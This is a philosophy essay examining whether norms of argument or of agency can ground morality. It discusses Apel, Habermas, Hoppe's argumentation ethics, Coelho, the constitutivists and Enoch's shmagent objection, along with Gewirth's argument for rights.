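Kettner defends Apel's starting point but draws a much more modest conclusion from it. He thinks argument contains a morality that covers everyone capable of arguing. It requires them to recognise each other as free and equal partners, and to take seriously how their moves in an argument affect other people as reasoners. He calls this morality too thin to compete with ordinary morality. Someone can make a habit of it and extend it beyond discussion, but Kettner describes the result as one moral stance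 among others, not one that the norms of argument imply.

*Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas* shows how little the thin version settles. It supports moralities that let people examine their basic beliefs over those that forbid this, but it gives no reason to prefer a Christian morality to a Muslim one, or an ethics of human dignity to an Aristotelian ethics of virtue. One could add that a newborn child cannot argue, so a norm owed only to possible arguers must be extended to protect her. Kettner's account fits the minister best because it explains what he owed the editor during the debate and leaves the case against closing her newspaper to be made on other grounds.

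### The sceptic who refuses to argue

Apel's argument works, if at all, only against a sceptic who argues. Habermas imagined a sceptic who realises this and says nothing. This sceptic never commits a performative contradiction, because he asserts nothing that could conflict with the norms of asserting it.

Apel regarded the silent sceptic as irrelevant to the justification of the norms of discourse, and he had a point. A proof in arithmetic is no worse if someone refuses to read it. But the sceptic still matters to the question of whether those norms bind people outside the discussion. Two people discussing whether he ought to keep his promises may have to accept all the norms of discourse, but it does not follow that the sceptic is subject to them or has any reason to follow them.

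Habermas himself replied that nobody can stay silent for long. The sceptic can refuse to argue, but he still belongs to the society he grew up in, which depends on communication, and every day he has to answer yes or no to what other people say to him. In Habermas's view, he could escape this only through suicide or serious mental illness. Since everyday communication already involves people recognising each other as responsible, and argument only makes this explicit, Habermas called the refusal to argue an empty gesture.

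Apel objected that this begs the question and commits a naturalistic fallacy, inferring how things ought to be from how they are. The fact that people depend on communication doesn't by itself establish that its norms are valid. Paolicchi agrees, though he thinks Habermas was right to look for an answer in everyday life.

Even if everyday communication has norms with authority, they require less than the norms of argument. A man who asks a baker for a loaf has to speak intelligibly and presumably has to intend to pay, but he doesn't have to let the baker question any assertion, or hear from everyone affected by the price of wheat. A sergeant who orders soldiers to halt communicates with them without inviting an open discussion among equals. Habermas wrote that the presuppositions of everyday communication are at least partly the same as those of argument. The shared part includes meaning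 what one says, but it does not seem to include the unlimited openness and equality on which discourse ethics depends.

The sceptic also doesn't have to give up communication altogether. He can talk honestly with his family and lie to strangers, as many people do without any sign of mental illness. He can decline individual conversations, just as Hanson's chess player could leave one game and carry on with the others. Habermas later conceded, in another passage that Paolicchi quotes, that the rules of discourse are not strictly unavoidable, since people can also act in ways that do not aim at mutual understanding. Whether some more basic activity is inescapable is a separate question about agency.

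### Hoppe's argument for property

The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who wrote his doctorate under Habermas, used the same kind of argument for a very different purpose. In *The Ultimate Justification of the Private Property Ethic* (1988), he tried to show that nobody can argue against libertarian property rights without performative contradiction. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People can justify a norm only by arguing for it.
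2. Arguing is an action, and each arguer needs exclusive control of his or her own body to perform it.
3. So anyone who argues already accepts that people own their bodies.
4. People can't survive, let alone argue, without also using land, food and other scarce things. If they first needed the consent of everyone who might want those things later, nobody could use anything.
5. So whoever first puts an unowned thing to use becomes its owner.

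Robert Murphy and Gene Callahan criticised Hoppe's argument in *Hans-Hermann Hoppe's Argumentation Ethic* (2006), in the Journal of Libertarian Studies. They are sympathetic to libertarian conclusions but think that Hoppe has proved far less than he claims. At most, they argue, he has shown that people own the parts of their bodies they need for debating, and only while the debate lasts, because the supposed contradiction ends when the debate does. People can debate without legs, for example, so the argument doesn't establish who owns them.

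Murphy and Callahan also distinguish using a thing from owning it. The Stoic Epictetus, for example, studied philosophy in Rome while he was a slave. He could use his own tongue to argue, although another man owned him under Roman law. His case shows that people can argue without owning themselves, so a person who enters an argument does not thereby concede that everyone in it is a self-owner. It doesn't show that his master had any moral right to him.

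The lawyer Stephan Kinsella had answered an earlier version of their critique in *Defending Argumentation Ethics* (2002), and the economist Walter Block published a rejoinder in 2011. Kinsella mainly argues that all justification takes place in argument, including the justification of what people do when they are not arguing. An aggressor can use force without arguing, but if he claims to be justified, he has to argue for it, and then, on this view, he accepts norms that his aggression violates.

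This is close to Apel's reply to the scope problem, and it has the same weakness. A rule does not have to include the conditions under which people discuss it. Monks can discuss a vow of silence only by speaking, but they can argue aloud, without contradiction, that everyone should be silent from tomorrow. Someone can likewise leave an opponent in control of his body during a debate and argue that the state may conscript him next year. The proposal may be bad, but it doesn't contradict anything its proposer conceded by arguing for it.

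The Belgian legal philosopher Frank van Dun also defended Hoppe, in *Argumentation Ethics and the Philosophy of Freedom* (2009). He gives more weight to the obligation to be reasonable, which is hard to argue against. If people ought to be reasonable all the time, the time limit becomes less important. But the argument then depends on this obligation, and much more is needed to derive property rights from it. A reasonable person might listen to someone's case for owning a field and conclude that the field should belong to the village.

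*Dissecting Hoppe's Argumentation Ethics*, a critique in the Journal of Libertarian Studies, discusses both the charge of performative contradiction and the supposed purpose of arguing. The charge depends on a link between arguing and believing in ownership, but arguing seems to express much less. A kidnapper who wants to hear his captive's answers can leave her ungagged, discuss politics with her, and even change his mind because of what she says, without believing that she is free to go.

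Hoppe treats argument as a way of dealing with conflict without violence. If that were its purpose, an arguer who endorsed violence would be working against it. But people also argue to pass an examination or to find out whether a theorem is true. Kettner thinks that argument does have a defining aim, which is to reach agreement about the merits of reasons, but he notes that people also use arguments to fight and to insult each other. A defender of Hoppe could reply that only the peaceful kind is genuine argument. People with other aims would then be doing something else, and the norms of argument would apply to them no more than the rules of chess apply to the beginners who play almost-chess.

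Hoppe and Habermas also reach conclusions that can conflict. Under Hoppe's rule, the first user of a spring owns it, whatever happens to people who arrive later. Under (U), that rule is valid only if the latecomers can accept its consequences for them, and thirsty latecomers may well reject them. Both men claimed to derive their principles from the presuppositions of argument. At least one of them must have relied on something that argument does not presuppose, and the gaps in the two derivations suggest that both did.

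### Coelho and the conditions of inquiry

In December 2025, in an essay on his blog thiagovscoelho, Thiago Coelho proposed another way to get from norms of argument to norms of conduct. He begins with a truth-norm for philosophical dialogue, under which participants should not assert what they think false, should withdraw claims that fail, and should not argue merely to win. By itself this norm covers only dialogue. But Coelho points out that it works only if people can trust each other to follow it, and what people do elsewhere can destroy that trust. Propaganda, workplace intimidation and falsified research all make honest inquiry harder, even if nobody involved is having a philosophical discussion.

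He therefore proposes a "social-pragmatic truth-norm", which forbids any act that would make the truth-norm insecure if morality generally permitted it. He thinks it rules out lying without exception:

1. Inquiry depends on people being able to trust each other's honesty.
2. Moral norms outrank all others, so nothing could hold back a person whom morality permitted to lie.
3. If morality permitted lying in certain circumstances, nobody could tell when a speaker believed those circumstances had arisen.
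4. So nobody could safely rely on anyone, and inquiry would lose its basis.

Coelho's argument deals with scope better than Apel's or Hoppe's. In his account, argument is causally connected to other conduct, so the connection still holds after the conversation ends. Coelho also admits that his norm is not a complete ethics. It gives little guidance on kindness or the distribution of wealth, for instance.

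The fourth step is too strong, however. Most people think it permissible to lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, and they know that most others agree, yet they still do science together. Inquiry needs a good deal of trust, but not certainty that nobody will ever feel entitled to lie. Coelho's reasoning much better supports a strong rule against deception where inquiry depends on honesty, such as in laboratories, schools and courts, than a rule without exceptions.

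A person who doesn't care about inquiry is a harder case. Imagine a farmer who is content with what she knows and doesn't want to discover more. Coelho can tell her that nobody could defend lying in a philosophical dialogue about conduct. But he defines such dialogues as ones that operate under his norm, and he says that a person who won't give up a refuted position has left the dialogue for some other game. The farmer never entered the dialogue, and she doesn't share Coelho's ranking of truth above every other aim, which he himself calls an ambitious presupposition.

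She has some reason to care about inquiry, because she relies on vets and weather forecasts, and both depend on honest research. But that reason comes from her concern for her animals and her harvest, so it supports protecting inquiry only as far as inquiry helps with such things. It also gives her little reason to be honest in small matters. If she sells a neighbour a cow she knows is sick and swears it is healthy, she won't harm veterinary science. The obvious objection to the lie is that it cheats the neighbour, which would be just as good an objection if neither of them had ever cared about inquiry.

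## Agency as a practice no one can leave

The farmer who sells her neighbour a sick cow can avoid taking part in inquiry, but she can't sell the cow without acting. Constitutivists about action try to build on this, arguing that some norms have authority because they are part of what it is to act. If being an agent is enough to make someone subject to a norm, and nobody can avoid being an agent, the norm may bind everyone.

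Ferrero describes agency as the capacity to guide one's conduct by the reasons one sees for it, and to ask for and give such reasons. He notes that constitutivists must show both that agency is not optional and that norms of rationality and morality follow from its nature. The debate has mostly been about whether agency is optional, though deriving moral norms from agency may be harder.

### What every action is supposed to aim at

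In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard asks what makes a movement a person's own action, unlike the kick of his leg when a doctor taps his knee. She answers that the movement has to come from him as a whole, not just from some force at work in him. If he always acted on his strongest desire, he would be a collection of desires rather than a single agent. She thinks he becomes a single agent by acting on principles he could will as laws for everyone, as Kant's categorical imperative requires. So every action is partly an attempt at self-constitution, which means making oneself into a unified agent.

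If an attempt had to succeed to count as an action, nobody could ever act wrongly. Korsgaard avoids this conclusion by comparing actions with houses. A house is meant to give shelter, so a builder who puts up a leaky one has built a bad house, even if he never accepted that standard. Similarly, she thinks an unjust action is a defective action.

The American philosopher J. David Velleman thinks that action aims at self-understanding. In an example from *Practical Reflection* (1989), you are walking up Fifth Avenue when you realize that you don't know what you are doing there, so you stop. In *How We Get Along* (2009), he argues that a drive to make sense of ourselves influences everything we do, including which desires we pursue and how we fit them together. On his view, an action is better, as an action, the more sense it makes to the person performing it.

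Both philosophers expect the norms of agency to bind people in a way that the rules of a game do not. A reason to play a game has to come from outside it, but constitutivists hope that no one needs a further reason to be an agent, because a person who asks what he should do is already one.

### Enoch's shmagent

In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch objects that this argument leaves open why anyone should be an agent. He imagines a shmagent, "a nonagent who is very similar to agents" but lacks whatever is constitutive of agency. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that nobody can act without aiming at self-constitution, he replies that he is happy to perform "shmactions" instead.

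Enoch's model is a chess player who, like the man at the computer at two in the morning, has no reason to care about winning. Applied to agency, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The norms of an activity give people authoritative reasons only if they have a reason to take part in it.
2. Someone outside agency can ask for a reason to take part in agency.
3. The norms of agency can't supply that reason, since they have authority only over those who already have it.
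4. So the norms of agency are not the source of all authoritative reasons.

The shmagent can accept that morality has authority over him and deny only that this authority comes from the nature of agency. Appealing to "uberagency", Ferrero's name for a wider activity that includes both agency and shmagency, would not help, because one could then imagine someone who doesn't care about uberagency, and so on without end.

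### Ferrero's reply

Ferrero argued in 2009 that the comparison with chess breaks down, because agency differs from ordinary activities in two ways.

According to Ferrero, agency has a wider jurisdiction than any other practice, because anyone who plays chess, makes a promise or argues is also acting. A player who gets up from the board to catch a train is still acting, even though leaving is not a move in the game. Ferrero also considers someone who suspends all her ordinary activities to ask whether any of them is worthwhile. She may have stopped being a chess player or a lawyer for the moment, but she is still an agent, because working out what to do is an exercise of agency.

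Agency is also closed under reflection. A person can consider whether chess is worth playing without playing it. But to consider whether agency is worthwhile, she has to look for reasons for and against it and be ready to act on what she finds, which is already exercising agency. These two features make agency inescapable, in the sense that nobody can ask what to do without being engaged in it.

Ferrero accepts that people stop being agents when they fall asleep, lose consciousness or die, and that they can also leave agency deliberately, by taking a sleeping pill or by suicide. But a person who is considering suicide is not a shmagent, because she is not indifferent to reasons. She is asking whether her circumstances give her a good enough reason to end her life, and with it her agency, and she would need to go on acting as an agent to carry out any decision she reached.

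Beings truly indifferent to agency could exist, but they couldn't object to constitutivism. Ferrero says that if one of them happened to make the same sounds as Enoch's shmagent, it would threaten constitutivism no more than a parrot that had learned to recite them.

Enoch also suggested that a person who can't leave agency might still take part half-heartedly or under protest. Ferrero replies that someone can play chess this way, as the woman at gunpoint does, but that pretending is itself an intentional action, so anyone who pretends to be an agent is one.

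Ferrero's argument avoids a difficulty that Apel faced with the norms of argument. The minister who signs an order closing a newspaper has stopped arguing, and the silent sceptic never starts, but both are acting. If agency has norms, they apply to the minister when he signs the order as well as when he debates.

Ferrero admits, however, that the reply disarms the shmagent without refuting him. It also doesn't guarantee that people have reason to be agents, and Ferrero finds a paradox in the possibility that they don't. A chess player who discovers a conclusive reason never to play should stop at once. But if a woman discovered that she had no reason to be an agent, any step she took to stop being one would itself be a response to a reason, and so an exercise of agency. The rational requirement would be that something happen to her, not that she do something. Ferrero suspects that something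 may be wrong with asking agents to justify their agency in this way.

### Being unable to leave

Enoch (2011) answered in *Shmagency revisited* that being unable to leave an activity doesn't give its norms authority over people. He describes himself as a latent and grudging patriot. He rejects patriotism on moral grounds, but his country's flag, its anthem and its tennis team's results still move him. He has tried to stop caring and can't. Pointing out that he does care doesn't answer his question of whether he should.

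The case of the patriot shows that a motive, like the rules of a caste, can be inescapable without being authoritative. One could reply that the patriot can step back from his patriotism and criticize it, whereas nobody can step back from agency as a whole. But the fact that people have to use the standards of agency to criticize anything doesn't show that those standards are correct.

Enoch also denies that his argument needs a real shmagent to ask the question. He imagines a philosopher who argues, in a paper, that writing philosophy papers is intellectually corrupting. She may be a hypocrite, but if her argument is sound, everyone who writes such papers has a problem. He thinks the demand for a reason to be an agent is similarly a problem for constitutivists, whether or not any shmagent could make it.

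If he is right about this, he can drop premise 2, that someone outside agency can ask for a reason to take part. The argument then rests mainly on premise 1, that an activity's norms give people reasons only if they already have a reason to take part. Ferrero's reply doesn't address that premise. According to Leffler's *New Shmagency Worries* (2019), Ferrero later explained that he meant the shmagent's inability to stand outside agency only to block a challenge from outside, and that the authority of agency's norms could have some other explanation. That is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't provide the other explanation.

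### Does an agent need a reason to be one?

In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) argues that constitutivists should stop talking about inescapability, because people can escape agency by going to bed. They may have to perform one more action to do so, but Silverstein also has to do something in his office in order to leave it, and that doesn't make his office inescapable.

Silverstein distinguishes two versions of the shmagent's question. When an agent asks it, it makes sense. A patient may wonder whether to have a general anaesthetic, and a soldier whether to throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades. Agents can answer such questions by applying the norms of agency, and sometimes the answer will be to stop being an agent. Suppose all action aims at pleasure, so that an agent ought to do whatever brings her the most pleasure. Since people often enjoy themselves more when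 they aren't trying to, this norm might well require her to take a nap. It would still have authority over her while she decided. Silverstein concludes that agents don't need a reason to be agents before the norms of agency can give them other reasons, and so he rejects premise 1 in the case of agency.

Silverstein rejects premise 2 as well, because he thinks the question makes no sense when a non-agent asks it. Nobody can wake up for a reason, since a sleeping person isn't yet able to act for one. Squirrels do many things, but he holds that they don't do them for reasons, and so have no reasons for action. A shmagent would likewise have no reasons for action, so there would be no unanswered question about what he has reason to do.

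Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, disagrees with Silverstein about the shmagent but reaches a similar conclusion. She thinks a being who never acts might still be good at theoretical reasoning, and could read Enoch's paper and wonder whether agents have any reason to be agents. So she sees nothing impossible in premise 2, and rejects premise 1.

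Her argument is about explanation in general. A hundred objects may be red because of how their surfaces reflect light, and this explanation would work even if nothing else in the world were red. In the same way, the nature of agency might explain why a hundred considerations are reasons, without any further reason to be an agent. Such a reason wouldn't help a constitutivist much anyway. If it came from outside agency, constitutivism would no longer be the whole story, and if it came from agency, the constitutivist would still have to explain how agency can produce reasons.

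Hanson applies her distinction between the two kinds of escape to Enoch's objection. If he means that people can leave agency's jurisdiction, showing that nobody can would answer him, but Enoch says that this reply misses the point. She concludes that he must be objecting that the norms of agency lack force of their own. In that case, he is relying on premise 1, and his evidence for it comes from chess, which other activities need not resemble.

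Paakkunainen and Hanson are right that Enoch hasn't proved premise 1, but rejecting that premise doesn't show that agency's norms have any authority. Paakkunainen accepts this and says constitutivists still owe an explanation of how agency produces reasons. She imagines a game of stealing food from children. The game has standards of good play, and a person might be unable to stop playing, but it gives nobody a reason to steal the food. Constitutivists have to explain what agency has that this game lacks.

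Silverstein answers that to be a reason is just to be suitably related to the aim of agency. This would explain a great deal if true. But suppose psychologists discovered that every human action aims at dominating somebody. On this account, people would then have authoritative reasons to dominate each other, and no other reasons for action to weigh against them. Most of us would sooner doubt the account than accept this. A constitutivist can reply that agency has no such aim, and that its real aim supports better norms. The authority of agency's norms would then seem more credible partly because of what they require, so constitutivists can't put off saying what they require.

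### Martians and minimal agents

Leffler revives premise 2 by describing shmagents who are much more sophisticated than parrots or squirrels. Suppose Korsgaard is right about what agency involves. Leffler's Martians are intelligent and well informed, and they weigh facts for and against what they might do. But their behaviour comes entirely from combinations of beliefs and desires. They don't act on universal principles, and nothing in their psychology commits them to the categorical imperative. By Korsgaard's standards they are not agents, but they certainly seem to have reasons. A Martian could therefore stand outside agency and ask whether to become an agent. Constitutivism would also fail to explain the Martians' reasons, which makes it less likely to explain ours correctly.

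The obvious reply is that the Martians are agents. Ferrero distinguishes the general concept of agency from particular theories of it, such as Korsgaard's. A Martian who deliberates, chooses and gives reasons seems to fit the general concept, so the example is evidence against Korsgaard's theory and not against constitutivism as such. I think this reply succeeds, but a theory of agency that includes the Martians offers less from which to derive moral norms.

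Evan Tiffany had made a related point in *Why Be an Agent?* (2012). As Leffler reports, he accepts that nobody can question agency from outside, but only if "agency" means something minimal, such as the ability to act for reasons. Constitutivists derive their norms from something much richer. On Tiffany's view, premise 2 is false of minimal agency but true of the rich kind, because a minimal agent can ask why she should be an agent of Korsgaard's sort. Leffler objects that this begs the question, since Korsgaard thinks there is only one relevant kind of agency, which includes all these commitments. But Korsgaard has to defend that claim, and the Martians are a reason to doubt it.

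Michael Smith avoids the problem differently. According to Leffler, Smith holds that a person's reasons depend on what that person would want if they functioned perfectly as an agent. This standard applies even to people who don't meet it, so it doesn't matter whether anyone can escape being an ideal agent. Leffler objects that Smith hasn't shown why people should listen to an ideal adviser rather than a "shmideal" one who is merely good enough, as a knife can be sharp enough to slice bread without being perfectly sharp.

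### Gewirth's argument from agency to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive duties to other people from something close to minimal agency. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he assumes only that agents act voluntarily and for purposes, which is true of the Martians too. He then asks what any agent has to accept from her own point of view. Suppose that Ada is opening a bakery. The argument goes roughly like this:

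1. Ada acts for a purpose, so she regards it as good, at least in the sense that she thinks it worth pursuing.
2. She can't successfully pursue this or any other purpose without some freedom and well-being.
3. So she must regard her freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So she must hold that she has a right to them, and that other people ought not to take them away.
5. Her ground for claiming this right is simply that she is an agent with purposes.
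6. So she must accept that every agent with purposes has the same right.

Freedom here means control over one's own behaviour, and well-being includes life, health and the other general conditions of successful action. If the argument works, an agent who violates other people's rights contradicts herself, whatever she wants and whatever practices she has joined. Gewirth called his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency.

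He has a good argument for step 5. Suppose Ada were a duchess and claimed the right because of her title. She would then have to say that without the title she would have no such right, although she would need her freedom just as much. So if her need for freedom as an agent supports her claim, it supports the same claim for a baker or a beggar.

Most critics attack the move from step 3, "I need this", to step 4, "others must let me have it". For example, two shipwrecked sailors might struggle over one lifebelt. Each needs it to go on doing anything at all, and each may fight hard for it, but neither has to think that the other has a duty to let go.

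Gewirth replies that Ada can't deny having the right, because she would then have to accept that others may take away her freedom, which contradicts her belief that she must have it. But the two are consistent, because "must" describes what she needs and "may" describes what others are allowed to do. The sailor can say "I must have the belt, but you may try to take it" without contradicting himself. Ada could also refuse to use the language of rights and permissions, and protect her freedom by physical means, such as a strong door.

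Gewirth stresses that the right in step 4 is not yet a moral one. Ada claims it from her own standpoint, for the sake of her own purposes. This makes step 4 easier to accept, but it weakens what follows from it. What Ada has accepted is:

For the sake of Ada's purposes, others ought to leave Ada free.

Applied to everyone, this becomes:

For every agent x, for the sake of x's purposes, others ought to leave x free.

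Ada can agree with this and still lock a rival baker in his cellar. She knows that his purposes require her to let him out, but she can ask why his purposes should matter to her. To give her a duty, Gewirth needs a stronger conclusion:

For every agent x, others ought to leave x free.

The words "for the sake of x's purposes" have been left out, much as philosophers leave out "according to these rules" when they move from the rules of a practice to a plain "ought".

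In a related criticism, Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that a person who wants others to leave her alone doesn't have to think of herself as making rules for everyone. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that claiming a right presupposes socially established rules, and that doing so without them would be like presenting a cheque in a society without money. If MacIntyre is right, step 4 relies on a practice that agents could lack. Gewirth can answer that he needs only the thought that others ought not to interfere, which people can have without any institution of rights, but people can also live without that thought.

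Gewirth still has defenders. In *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991), Deryck Beyleveld set out dozens of objections to the argument and tried to answer them all. But I don't see how the argument can succeed without assuming that one agent's needs can give other agents reasons. That assumption is very plausible, but it is a bridge principle, and Gewirth's conclusion would depend mostly on it.

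### How much agency contains

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard argued that reasons are shared from the start. If I call out your name, she said, I give you a reason to stop, and even if you ignore me, you can't hear your name as mere noise. She is right that people constantly treat each other's words as giving them reasons. But you can understand why I want you to stop without giving my wish any weight in your own deliberation. A pickpocket who hears his victim shout "Stop!" can know what she wants without counting it as a reason to stop.

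Walden (2018), in *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, calls Korsgaard's argument from self-constitution "heroic" and also describes a less direct route. On this view, agency is an "interactive kind", a category whose nature can change as its members respond to being placed in it. Being an agent then commits people to negotiating with each other about what agency is, rather than to any particular behaviour. Walden identifies this negotiation with the lawmaking in Kant's Realm of Ends, an ideal community whose members make laws for themselves and each other. The idea is attractive because people learn to be agents from other people, but a universal ethics requires the negotiation to include everyone. Slaveholders could still be agents while negotiating only with each other about how an agent should live and refusing to listen to the people they enslaved.

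Kieran Setiya doubts that agency has enough content for any of these projects. In *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), he argues that acting for a reason takes little more than doing something on some ground and knowing what one is doing and why. The agent doesn't have to see any good in what she does. A smoker who lights a cigarette for pleasure, while thinking this a bad reason, is still acting for a reason. If action requires so little, we can't learn from its nature which reasons are good. Silverstein treats this objection as separate from the shmagent's and has argued against it elsewhere. In his doctoral thesis, Leffler (2019) examines the leading constitutivists' accounts of agency and finds that their attempts to ground morality in agency rest on implausible assumptions.

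A moneylender who breaks his debtors' fingers is a good test for the two theories. He has done this for thirty years, knows that he does it for the money, and finds nothing puzzling about himself. By Velleman's standard of self-understanding, his actions seem to be very good. Velleman claims only that people who have to make sense to each other as well as to themselves will tend, over time, to develop ways of living that favour morality, not that his theory rules out people like the moneylender. This tendency may hold for most people, but the moneylender's debtors already understand him, so he has no need to change.

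Korsgaard would also argue that the moneylender can't will his principle as a law for everyone, and so has failed to unify himself. But he seems to be more than a heap of desires, since he keeps to his plans, resists temptation and does what he decides to do, perhaps more reliably than many kinder people. Korsgaard can insist that real unity requires principles that other people could share, but the moneylender manages to act without that kind of unity.
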